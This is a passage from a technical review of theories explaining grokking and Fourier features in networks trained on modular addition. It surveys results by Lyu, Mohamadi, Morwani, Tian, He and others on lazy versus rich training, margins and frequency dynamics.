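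The comparison also separates leaving the lazy regime from building the circuit, which the account tends to merge. Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss showed that the transformer made little use of its key frequencies until it had fitted the training set. If the linear approximation fails before then, the features are already changing, but not yet into the ones that solve the task. The lazy account would then describe only the first of two steps.

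Kumar and colleagues don't use the algorithm in their argument. In their appendix, they treat studies of modular representations as a separate line of work, because examining representations this way is "only possible when you fix a specific task of interest". They add that algorithmic tasks are neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. They take the architecture, the training settings and the published effect of weight decay from Nanda and colleagues. They didn't examine the frequencies in the retrained transformers, so their runs don't show whether a network that generalizes without delay learns the same circuit.

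### A theorem about the turn

In November 2023, Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a network can switch abruptly from a lazy solution to a rich one. Their theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Training starts from weights $s\,\bar\theta$, with $s$ large and the network's initial output zero, and uses a small weight decay $\lambda$.

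At first, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction barely changes, so at time $t$ they are approximately $s e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$. Because the network is homogeneous, its output is $(s e^{-\lambda t})^L$ times the output of a network with weights close to $\bar\theta$. For $s=10$ and $L=2$, this factor is 100 at the start. A tiny turn of the weights, multiplied by 100, is enough to fit the training data. But the factor keeps falling, and it reaches 1 at

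$$t=\frac{\ln s}{\lambda}$$

From then on, a tiny turn no longer fits the data, and the network has to change direction substantially.

For classification, Lyu and colleagues proved that both sides of this moment have a definite character as $s$ grows and $\lambda$ shrinks along with it. Take any small constant $c$. At time $(1-c)\ln s/\lambda$, the network classifies exactly as a linear model on its starting features would, if that model had the largest possible margin on the training data. Before time $(1+c)\ln s/\lambda$, the direction of its weights comes close to a solution of a different problem:

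$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12|\theta|^2\quad\text{such that every training example has a margin of at least 1}$$

The best solution to this problem is the most efficient one in Varma and colleagues' sense. The theorem therefore supports part of their theory and adds a reason for the delay, which they had to assume. An important gap is that the theorem shows only that the network approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum, which need not be the best solution.

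The formula resembles *Omnigrok*'s delay of $\ln(w_0/w_c)/\lambda$, but the explanation is different. Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so a favorable range of norms cannot by itself explain better generalization. In their account, the norm matters because it determines how much the weights must change direction to fit the data.

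### A multiplication table

A regression version of the theorem applies to filling in a table with missing entries, where the lazy solution is easy to see. Lyu and colleagues used a table of 97 rows and 97 columns whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $ij/97^2$, and trained the network on 5% of the entries. For this model, the lazy solution memorizes the training entries, copies each one to its mirror position, since $ij=ji$, and puts 0 everywhere else. The low-norm solution can use the fact that every row of the table is a multiple of the same row.

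With $s=10$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the formula predicts the turn at $2.303/10^{-4}$, or about 23,000 units of time, which is about 230,000 steps of 0.1 units each. In the experiment, the network fitted its training entries in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped sharply only after about a million. The prediction is too low by a factor of roughly four, which is reasonably close for a theorem about the limit of very large $s$. In the formula, the delay is also much more sensitive to weight decay than to the starting weights. Doubling $s$ to 20 lengthens the delay by 30%, while halving $\lambda$ doubles it.

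### Misgrokking

The theorem does not guarantee that the late solution generalizes better than the early one. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple network whose output is linear in its input. Training is biased toward a rule that spreads weight over many inputs during the lazy phase, and later toward one that uses few.

They first trained it on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, of which only three mattered. Ignoring constant factors, a rule that spreads its weight across all the inputs needs about 300,000 examples to generalize here, while one that concentrates it on a few needs about 100. The network grokked. They then trained it on 32 examples labeled by a rule that used all the inputs and separated the two classes by a wide gap. They call the result misgrokking, because the network reached perfect test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing.

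In misgrokking, unlike in ungrokking, the training data stay the same throughout. Misgrokking also limits what an efficiency argument can establish, because smaller weights help only when they can express the true rule. A complete explanation of grokking on modular addition therefore has to show that small weights can express addition.

### Modular addition as motivation

Lyu and colleagues opened their paper with an experiment on modular addition but proved nothing about that task. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs modulo 97. It fitted the training set in about a million steps and generalized after about ten million. Weight decay acts on a timescale of one divided by the product of the learning rate and $\lambda$, which is five million steps in this run, so generalization came at about the expected time. Larger starting weights and smaller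 weight decay both delayed it. Pearce and colleagues had found that a similar ReLU network failed to generalize even with weight decay. Since this one did generalize, their result probably reflects particular settings or a shorter run.

Without weight decay, the same network still generalized, but its test accuracy rose from about 0 to 100% between times $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$, far beyond the reach of an ordinary run. Lyu and colleagues reached these times by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. Nanda and colleagues had found that their transformer never generalized without weight decay. The two findings are compatible if that transformer also generalizes this slowly.

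Like weight decay, random noise in the training answers can move a network away from its lazy solution. Lyu and colleagues derive a case of this from earlier work. The network fits its data, then drifts toward flatter regions of the loss and generalizes after a time of order $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Millidge's addendum had informally proposed this kind of drift, which is proved here only for a very simple network.

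Lyu and colleagues describe the reverse-engineering of modular addition as a source of progress measures, but they object that nobody had explained why those measures make progress. Their theorem doesn't explain it either, because it contains no frequencies and applies equally to tasks without waves. They use modular addition as motivation, and the decoded circuit is at most something their approach could explain later.

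### Why a kernel cannot learn to add

In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues applied this explanation to modular addition itself. They used Gromov's two-layer network with quadratic activations and set out to prove that the network must fail during lazy training and can succeed afterwards.

Their argument for the failure rests on the one-hot inputs, which carry no information about the order of the numbers. If someone relabeled all the numbers, a network with random starting weights would learn the scrambled table exactly as easily as the real one. In a very wide network, the kernel then depends only on whether two questions share their first number or their second. It does not depend on whether they have the same answer, as $6+8$ and $5+9$ do. For a pair outside the training set, the score of any candidate answer is therefore a constant, plus something that depends only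 on $a$, plus something that depends only on $b$. In the full table, every answer appears exactly once in each row and each column, so neither part helps to pick out the right one.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers kernels with random variation. If such a kernel is trained on less than a certain fraction of all $p^2$ pairs, a fraction that does not depend on $p$, its expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. They also proved that a mildly wide network can fit its training data perfectly in the lazy regime. Together these results explain how a network can memorize its training data and fail to generalize, and they do not require decoding a memorizing circuit.

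Symmetry under relabeling prevents learning only when the kernel is also fixed. The full training process has the same symmetry, and the network still learns to add.

The theorem does not give the size of the constant fraction, so it doesn't establish that the 30% or 40% of the table used in the usual experiments is too little for a kernel. It also concerns squared error, not accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge that a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first for every input, and leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem.

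### A Fourier solution inside the proof

For the rich regime, Mohamadi and colleagues measure a network by its largest weight, because the Adam family of optimizers tends to keep that weight small. They proved that any network that fits its training pairs with a nearly maximal margin relative to its largest weight generalizes from about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors. This is about $p^{-1/3}$ of all pairs, a share that shrinks as $p$ grows, while the share a kernel needs cannot. At $p=113$ it comes to 2,600 pairs, or 21% of the table, ignoring constant factors. The separation is asymptotic, so the two requirements may not be far apart at the values of $p$ people use in training. If the network instead classifies whether a given triple $(a,b,c)$ is correct, the required share of all triples falls much faster, roughly as $1/p$.

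These bounds would be useless if every general solution needed very large weights. In the version with triples, doubling the largest weight multiplies the bound on the error by 64. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore had to show that a solution with small weights exists, and they did so with a Fourier construction. It uses $8p$ hidden neurons with no weight above 1, and they say it was inspired by Gromov's formula and the results of Nanda and colleagues. Copying neurons in a wider network allows even smaller weights. With eight copies of each neuron and all weights halved, each copy contributes an eighth as much, so the output is unchanged.

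The Fourier solution is therefore a premise here, unlike in the work of Kumar, Lyu, Varma and their colleagues. The proof requires some exact solution with small weights, and the Fourier solution is one. The proof uses very little else from the reverse-engineering work. It doesn't involve key frequencies, attention heads or ablations, and a reader can check the construction without assuming that any trained network uses it.

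The proof also does not show that training finds Fourier weights, because any solution with a sufficiently small largest weight would generalize, whatever its internal structure. In a footnote, Mohamadi and colleagues dispute Gromov's claim that gradient descent reaches the solution with cosines, saying that this did not match their experience. The footnote gives no measurements, whereas Gromov measured the phases of trained neurons. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained their networks with a different penalty from Gromov's, which may explain the disagreement.

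The evidence that training reaches small weights is experimental. With a very weak penalty on the largest weight, that weight did not grow as $p$ increased. Without the penalty, a few weights grew with $p$ when the network classified triples, but Mohamadi and colleagues consider this growth unimportant.

Mohamadi and colleagues also found that the kernel, in both the two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training. Kumar and colleagues did not find this behavior in the decoded transformer. The likely reason is the optimizer, since Mohamadi and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a penalty of only $10^{-20}$, while Nanda's set-up used AdamW and strong weight decay.

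Part of the late change in the kernel may also come from growth in the weights, since larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after a perfect fit. In this two-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the kernel by 16 without changing any feature's shape. Mohamadi and colleagues report the absolute change in the kernel, which doesn't separate weight growth from changes in the features.

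### Slow drift without a lazy start

Boursier and colleagues (2025) showed that the slow drift toward smaller norm does not depend on training starting in the lazy regime. Their theorem assumes neither homogeneous networks nor very large starting weights. During the drift, the weights move in the direction that reduces their norm fastest without raising the training loss.

For example, suppose a model has two weights that start at $(5, 1)$, and its only training example requires $w_1+w_2=2$. Training quickly takes the weights to the nearest solution, $(3, -1)$. Every pair that sums to 2 fits the example equally well, so only weight decay still has an effect. It shrinks the difference between the weights as $4e^{-\lambda t}$, and they approach $(1, 1)$. If $(1, 1)$ is the true rule, the correct answer to a test question that asks for $w_1$ alone is 1. The model's answer is 3 early on, about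 1.7 at time $1/\lambda$ and about 1.1 at time $3/\lambda$. The training loss stays near zero during this decay.

This model is linear, so its features never change. It still generalizes late, and Boursier and colleagues use this kind of linear regression as an example of grokking. A transition from lazy to rich training is therefore one possible cause of the delay, but a slow loss of norm can also cause it by itself. In a harder example, they recovered a 20-by-20 table of rank 3 from half of its entries. The network first fitted the data with a table whose rank was too high. Then all but three of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, decayed toward zero.

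Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, regression tasks cannot show grokking without weight decay. This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose polynomial network grokked a regression task without it. Much of the conflict comes from what counts as fitting the data. Under squared error, a network with zero training loss has no gradient, so it stops changing unless there is weight decay or noise. Kumar and colleagues' network had a low but nonzero training loss when its features began to change, so the remaining error could still change its weights. Neither result covers the decoded transformer. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues excludes classification tasks that a network can separate perfectly, because without weight decay the weights then grow without limit.

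### Features and output layer on different schedules

The lazy account links late generalization to late changes in the features, but features can improve before the network's answers do. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Akash Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured the features and the answers separately. (Tanishq Kumar led the 2023 paper.) They trained 20 two-layer ReLU networks on 80% of the pairs modulo 31, starting from an enlarged first layer, and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a range they had fixed in advance.

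Throughout that stretch, every network answered all its training questions correctly, and its training loss stayed within 8% of a value near 1.5. That is a high loss for a network with perfect training accuracy, since guessing gives 3.43. Test accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. At intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs, and tested it without putting it into the network. This new layer reached 90% test accuracy by step 6,500 in every run, while the networks needed between 9,600 and 11,700 steps to reach that accuracy. So for about 3,000 steps or more, the hidden features already supported good answers that the network's own output layer did not produce.

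To measure the features, they calculated the share of variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on $a+b$. This share rose from about 2% to about 12%. Even Gromov's exact solution would reach only 40%, because its neurons also carry the unwanted waves that cancel in the scores. The measure uses the structure of the task but no key frequencies. Because any function of $a+b$ counts toward it, it can show that features are improving but not which algorithm uses them.

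These networks were trained with an unusual update in which every step, apart from weight decay, had a fixed length however small the gradient was. This keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced this update with a normalized gradient in deeper networks, the networks still generalized, but their training loss kept falling while they did so. The theorems in the paper also start from specially constructed weights. A one-layer transformer gave a similar result at $p=113$ when it was trained with the same fixed-length steps and an output multiplier that shrank slowly from 2 to 1, much like an $\alpha$ that declines during training. In all ten runs, test accuracy rose toward 100% while training loss increased.

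## Theories that derive the Fourier features, November 2023 to 2026

The accounts based on lazy training explain why a network changes its features late, but not why the new features are waves. From November 2023, several theorists tried to explain the waves. Most of them studied Gromov's squared network, which has input weights $U(a)$ and $V(b)$ and output weights $W(c)$.

### The largest margin

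In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which weights of a given norm give a network the largest margin on a table, meaning its smallest lead over all the questions. They fixed the norm because larger weights increase any lead. Wei and colleagues had already proved that, with cross-entropy and a very weak penalty on the norm, the weights that minimize the training objective have nearly the largest possible margin for their norm.

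Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the full addition table for a prime $p>2$, the largest margin at norm 1 is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2/27}}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}$$

They also proved that every network with this margin has the same structure. Each active neuron has a single frequency, and its three lists of weights are cosines of equal size whose phases satisfy $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$. Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ appears in at least one neuron. Gromov had already shown that weights of this form can perform modular addition, and the theorem adds that no other weights do so with as large a margin.

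The proof first replaces the best wrong answer with the average of all the wrong ones. The lead over this average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so each neuron can be optimized by itself. Averaged over all questions, a neuron contributes

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k\ne 0}\hat U(k)\,\hat V(k)\,\hat W(-k)$$

where $\hat U(k)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $U$ at frequency $k$, a complex number that records the wave's strength and phase. Each term is largest when the three phases cancel, which gives Gromov's phase condition. The norm limits the total of the squared strengths. If a neuron divides its budget equally among four frequencies instead of using one, each strength is half as large, each product is an eighth as large, and the sum of the four products is half as large. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency.

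The second step is to combine such neurons so that the best wrong answer scores no higher than the average wrong answer. This requires all the wrong answers to have the same score, which happens when the network uses every frequency equally. In the earlier example with $p=7$, the three frequencies together gave the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5, for a lead of 3.5. If the network dropped frequency 3 and made the other two 1.5 times as strong, the lead would be only 2.4.

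This comparison depends on how the theorem measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's weight vector, add up the cubes and take the cube root. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight, so there is no advantage to having a few large neurons. Ordinary weight decay penalizes squared lengths, so doubling the weights gives eight times the output for four times the penalty. This favors fewer, larger neurons and may cause the network to drop some frequencies.

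The theorem requires all the frequencies, while Nanda's transformer used five of 56. These results are compatible because the transformer had a different architecture, activation function and penalty from the networks the theorem covers. McCracken and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs are closer to the theorem's, and they used nearly all the frequencies. The theorem therefore correctly describes the kind of network it covers, but it does not explain why the transformer used so few frequencies.

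Experiments at $p=71$ show a similar limit. When Morwani and colleagues trained a squared network with the penalty from the theorem, its margin approached the predicted maximum and nearly every neuron had a pure wave. In a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for only about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights. Morwani and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for certain groups, including the permutations of up to five objects. In the networks that theorem describes, each neuron uses a single representation, and the network as a whole uses every representation except the trivial one. But Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks relied mainly on two representations.

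The theorem assumes the full table, so it has no test set and implies nothing about a delay. It also describes the best weights without showing that training reaches them. Lyu and colleagues' theorem about late training does not supply that missing step, because it uses the ordinary norm and does not guarantee the best solution. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain the circuit that Nanda's and Chughtai's teams had observed, but their proof uses no measurements from a trained network.

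### Solutions built from smaller parts

In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024), Yuandong Tian of Meta looked for weights that minimize squared error instead of maximizing a margin. Tian showed that the loss of a squared network on the full table depends on the weights only through certain sums. Each neuron contributes a product of three Fourier coefficients to each sum. In one kind of sum, the coefficients come from $U$, $V$ and $W$, one from each, all at the same frequency. The other sums mix frequencies or use the same input twice. The loss is zero if every sum of the first kind equals 1 and all the others equal 0.

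Placing two networks side by side adds these sums. The sums are multiplied instead if every neuron of one network is paired with every neuron of the other and their coefficients are multiplied. If one small network makes some of the unwanted sums zero, a second makes the rest zero, and both keep the wanted sums at 1, then their product has zero loss.

Tian built a solution with six neurons per frequency by multiplying a three-neuron part by a two-neuron part. A smaller solution, with 254 neurons for $p=127$, uses four neurons at most frequencies and six at one, which offsets the terms left over from the groups of four. The same algebra produces a network that memorizes the addition table with one neuron per entry, or 16,129 neurons for the same $p$.

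Trained networks closely resemble these constructions. A network with 20 neurons, trained on addition modulo 7, ended with six neurons at each of its three frequencies, the same number as in the worked example of Gromov's formula. Tian also trained networks with 512 neurons at $p=23$, 71 and 127. About 95% of the groups of four or six neurons matched the predicted structure.

To explain why training would favor waves over memorizing, Tian proved that if one solution is the product of a smaller solution and another part, a path of zero loss connects the two. Weight decay could then move the network along the path to the smaller solution. But Tian did not prove that such a path leads away from the memorizing network, and acknowledged that the work "does not directly address grokking". Here too, the waves are what the theory is meant to explain, and the trained weights serve as a check. *Why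 Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) extends this algebra to infinitely wide networks. It argues that although other optimal solutions may exist, gradient-based training favors the algebraic ones under certain geometric constraints.

### How a memorizing network starts to learn waves

Tian's next paper, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), connects the waves to the delay. It divides training into three stages. In the first, lazy stage, the output layer fits the training answers while the hidden neurons barely change. If the fit were perfect, no error would remain to change the hidden neurons. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit by keeping the output weights slightly too small. In a wide network with small weight decay $\lambda$, the gradient reaching the hidden neurons is proportional to $\lambda$.

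This gradient carries information about the answers. In the second stage, it drives each neuron independently to increase the quantity

$$E=\frac12\sum_c\Big(\sum_{a+b=c}\big(h(a,b)-\bar h\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $h(a,b)$ is the neuron's activation on a training question, $\bar h$ is its average, and the inner sum covers the training questions whose answer is $c$. $E$ is large when a neuron responds similarly to questions with the same answer and differently to questions with different answers.

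Tian proved that waves follow from this definition, even though it doesn't assume them. With squared activation, an odd modulus and the full table, every local maximum of $E$ is a wave of a single frequency. All these maxima are equally high, and a neuron's starting weights determine which one it reaches. This agrees with Nanda and Lieberum's finding that the choice of key frequencies seems arbitrary. The maxima stay in place if there is enough training data, but too little creates others that don't generalize. In the third stage, neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and the gradient shifts toward the frequencies that are still missing.

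Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured almost the same quantity, which they call the Fourier fraction. It is the share of hidden variation that depends only on $a+b$. On the full table, this share equals the sum of $E$ over the neurons divided by their total variation, up to a constant factor. It rose early in their networks, as expected if hidden neurons are climbing toward the maxima of $E$. Their training rule differed from Tian's, though, so this supports Tian's general account more than the exact equations.

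Tian tested the theory on addition modulo 71 with 2,048 neurons and 40% of the pairs. The network grokked with $\lambda=0.0002$ but not with $\lambda=0$. The output weights changed before the hidden weights, as predicted. Tian presents the theory as a foundation for Varma and colleagues' assumptions about competing circuits.

Tian also argues that memorization has to come before feature learning, but the paper's own results suggest otherwise. If the output weights start near zero, the useful gradient is also present at the start of training. Starting them at exactly zero made networks learn features sooner, in some deeper networks about ten times sooner. Memorization therefore seems to come first because of the usual starting weights. The early gradient may also explain how Gromov's network could grok without weight decay, which the formula for the later gradient does not allow. As in Tian's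 earlier work, the decoded waves are the result to be derived, and the derivation does not rely on them.

### One frequency at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, describes training from very small starting weights. At first, all neurons are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output. Each one turns toward the direction that correlates best with the network's current error, but grows much more slowly. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, and the loss drops as the active neurons adjust together. The remaining dormant neurons then respond to the smaller error, and the process repeats.

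To study the order in which frequencies appear, Kunin and colleagues replaced one-hot inputs with a more general code. They chose a list $x$ of $p$ values and represented the number $a$ by shifting $x$ by $a$ places. The network had to output $x$ shifted by $a+b$ places. A dormant neuron's correlation with the error is a sum like the one Morwani and colleagues maximized, with each frequency weighted by its strength in $x$. The direction that maximizes this correlation is therefore a single wave at the strongest frequency. Six neurons are enough to learn that frequency exactly. It then disappears from the error, and the next strongest frequency takes its place.

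In one experiment with $p=20$, the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. A trained network with 18 neurons followed this sequence closely. The predicted minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long, other things being equal.

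With one-hot inputs, however, all frequencies have equal strength, so this theory does not predict an order in which they are learned in the standard task. Kunin and colleagues also assume, without proof, that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, and they have proved that their procedure matches real training only for a simpler, linear model. They train on the full table, so their theory explains why loss can fall in sudden steps but not why test accuracy would lag behind training accuracy. The paper aims to explain the Fourier features and uses the decoded networks only as motivation.

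### Competition within a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues at Yale studied the one-hot case in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. There, all frequencies are equally strong, so only the random starting weights can favor one over another. Their main network adds two numbers modulo 23 with 512 ReLU neurons and uses the same input weights for both. When they trained it on the full addition table, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. All 11 frequencies appeared, and the neurons at each frequency had evenly spread phases.

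Before training, every neuron contains a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let $x$ be the size of the wave in the input weights and $y$ its size in the output weights. Let $D$ be the phase mismatch, twice the input phase minus the output phase. With squared activation and very small weights, He and colleagues showed that training approximately follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2p\,xy\cos D,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=p\,x^2\cos D$$

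$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-p\left(4y-\frac{x^2}{y}\right)\sin D$$

These equations contain no terms from other frequencies or other neurons, so each wave develops on its own. If $D$ is near zero, the wave grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. If $D$ is more than 90°, the wave shrinks at first. When $x$ and $y$ start equal, $D$ moves toward zero under the third equation, and the wave can then grow.

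A small initial difference between frequencies can grow into a large one. Suppose two frequencies have no mismatch and $x=\sqrt2\,y$ for both, so that $dy/dt=2py^2$. If their output waves start at 0.0010 and 0.0012, the second reaches 0.030 by the time the first reaches 0.005, so an initial advantage of 20% has become a factor of six. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting size and mismatch.

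They proved three parts of this account for squared activation, small starting weights and the full table. A neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it during early training. Its phases line up while its weights are still of about the same order as at the start. If a neuron's frequencies all start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. The paper's introduction also presents the effect of starting size as proved, but the theorem assumes equal sizes. The evidence for that effect comes from simulations, although the equations make the reason for it easy to see.

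The evidence for ReLU networks is mostly experimental. For large $p$, He and colleagues proved that a training step on a pure wave also adds small waves at multiples of its frequency. Their strength falls with the square of the multiple, so the wave at three times the frequency is on the order of a ninth as strong. Trained ReLU neurons kept their main frequency, with slight additions at its multiples. Networks with squared activations often trained badly because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew all the others.

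One experiment suggests that squares are still a reasonable substitute for ReLU. After training a network with ReLU, the researchers replaced the activation function without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $x^2$ or $|x|$ but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. The trained weights therefore depend on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike. Salah and Yevick's networks had also failed to grok with odd activation functions.

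### Voting and false peaks

A single neuron gives a poor answer, because its scores contain unwanted waves that depend on its phase. He and colleagues describe the network as taking a vote among neurons with different phases. If the phases at one frequency are evenly spread, the unwanted waves cancel and the average score of a candidate $c$ is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w_k(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w_k(2b-c))$$

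The last two terms remain because both inputs share the same weights. They make the signal depend on $a-b$, which is also the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. Gromov's solution avoids them by giving the two inputs independent phases.

If the network uses all frequencies equally, the waves add up to narrow peaks. The score is then proportional to $-1$, plus $p/2$ if $c$ is the right answer, plus $p/4$ if $c$ equals $2a$ and another $p/4$ if it equals $2b$, all modulo $p$. For $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the right answer is 1, and the false peaks are at 6 and 3:

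| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.75 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 |

The false peaks rise half as far above the other scores as the true peak does. They don't cause errors, and once the weights are large enough, almost all of the probability goes to the right answer. This result is exact for squared activation if the phases are balanced, the neurons are equally strong and each frequency has the same number of neurons.

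He and colleagues also calculated how much the network gains from using many frequencies. They set the weights by hand, kept 128 neurons of fixed strength, and varied only the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, $3\times10^{-8}$ with eight and $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. Like Morwani and colleagues' theorem, this result makes it harder to explain why Nanda's transformer uses only five. The transformer's architecture or its penalty on the weights must make additional frequencies less advantageous than they are here.

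### A grokking run modulo 23

In their main grokking experiment, He and colleagues trained the ReLU network on 75% of the pairs (about 397 of 529) with a weight decay of 2. They divided the run into three stages.

In the first, which lasted until about step 2,200, the network memorized its training set. Test accuracy rose to around 70%, but only because the network treats $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ alike. The training set was a random 75% of the table, so about 72% of the test questions should have their mirror image in it. The network answered those correctly and failed on all the others. By about step 1,000, it had learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It learned those later.

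In the second stage, until about step 10,000, the weight norm kept growing, but each neuron's weaker frequencies faded and the test loss fell sharply. In the last stage, the norm shrank and test accuracy slowly approached 100%. He and colleagues infer from the rise and fall of the norm and the concentration of frequencies that the training loss drives the first stage, loss and weight decay act together in the second, and weight decay dominates the third. Their theorems assume the full table, so they do not prove that the stages occur or explain how long each lasts.

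He and colleagues see a resemblance to Tian's three stages, but the early stages differ. In Tian's theory, the hidden neurons barely change while the network memorizes. In He and colleagues' experiments, most of them already had a dominant frequency by the end of memorization, with noise at the other frequencies. The memorizing network therefore resembled an unfinished version of the general solution rather than a lazy network or a lookup table. This fits Liu and Lu's finding that memorization and generalization share neurons.

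The run also differs from Nanda's, in which the norm fell during circuit formation and the network at first made little use of its key frequencies. Because the table is so small, only about 40 test questions lacked a mirror image in the training set. Larger tables would better test whether memorization usually begins with waves.

### Do these theories assume what they explain?

He and colleagues found waves in trained weights and, guided by that finding, wrote equations in terms of frequencies to explain the waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this approach presupposes a connection between waves and modular addition that a theory should derive. They start instead from statistics of the training data, which they call probability signatures.

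For each first input $a$, a grid lists how often each second input $b$ occurs with each answer $c$. In the full addition table, each row of the grid has one nonzero entry, at $c=a+b$. Multiplying a list by this grid shifts it by $a$ places, up to a constant factor. When the starting weights are small and the activation function curves at zero, these grids determine the main part of the gradient. Simpler statistics, such as how often each answer occurs with a given $a$, are the same for every answer and drop out.

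The waves come from asking which lists a shift leaves unchanged except for a constant factor. If shifting by one place multiplies a list by $\omega$, then $p$ shifts multiply it by $\omega^p$. Since $p$ shifts return the list to where it started, $\omega^p=1$. The lists that satisfy this are the complex waves $e^{2\pi i k y/p}$, where $y$ is the position in the list. Writing $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ for one neuron's coefficients at one frequency, Wang and colleagues get

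$$\frac{d\hat u}{dt}\approx C\,\hat w\,\overline{\hat v}-\lambda\hat u$$

where $C$ is a constant and the bar reverses the phase of $\hat v$. Similar equations hold for $\hat v$ and $\hat w$. As in He and colleagues' equations, each frequency develops independently of the others.

Without weight decay, each frequency in the simplified equations would grow to infinity at a finite time that depends on its starting sizes and phases. With weight decay, the frequency with the earliest such time wins if that time comes before a limit inversely proportional to $\lambda$. Otherwise, the whole neuron shrinks toward zero. This analysis covers the effect of starting size, which He and colleagues' theorem leaves out. In the example with waves starting at 0.0010 and 0.0012, the times are in the ratio 1,000 to 833.

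Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on the full table modulo 7, using a network with 50 neurons and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. The simplified equations, started from the same weights, correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of those neurons, while guessing among the three frequencies would be right a third of the time. However, the equations cover only the main part of the gradient in one regime, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

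Liu and Lu had observed that networks initially fit wrong answers faster than right ones, and the same statistics explain why. Two examples reinforce each other when they share an input and have the same answer. In the addition table, each answer occurs only once for a given $a$, but random answers sometimes repeat. When 10% of answers are random and $p=113$, an example with a random answer has on average about two others that reinforce it, while an example with a correct answer has 0.2.

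To show that the method can predict unfamiliar features, Wang and colleagues applied it to XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and outputs 1 where they differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the signatures predict lists of +1s and −1s, called Hadamard patterns, instead of waves. Trained networks developed neurons that closely matched these patterns.

The objection mostly fails as a charge of circular reasoning. Any list of $p$ numbers is a sum of waves, so writing the weights in this form assumes nothing about what the network will learn. He et al. still had to show that the equations then separate by frequency and that one frequency dominates, and neither follows from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's Fourier fraction is the same whether one describes the activations that depend only on $a+b$ with waves or with an indicator for each answer. The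 objection is stronger against He et al.'s results on early training, which assume part of the pattern because each neuron starts with a single frequency. Their result on competition between frequencies does not need that assumption.

The objection is fairer as a point about how theorists find the right features. Earlier researchers had decoded the waves, so He and colleagues knew to look for them, while Wang and colleagues derive them from the addition table. But the shifts in that table express the symmetry of addition, and other theories had already used such symmetries. XOR on binary numbers is also a group and meets the conditions of Morwani and colleagues' theorem for groups, so that theorem already implies the Hadamard patterns. Tian's algebra covers the same class of groups. The statistical method would have a clearer advantage on an operation that is not a group, although it also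 needs the signatures to share a common set of waves or patterns. For addition, Wang and colleagues use the decoded circuit as both a target and a check, comparing the frequencies and phases they derive with those of trained networks.

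## Delayed generalization where there is no circuit to find, 2023 to 2026

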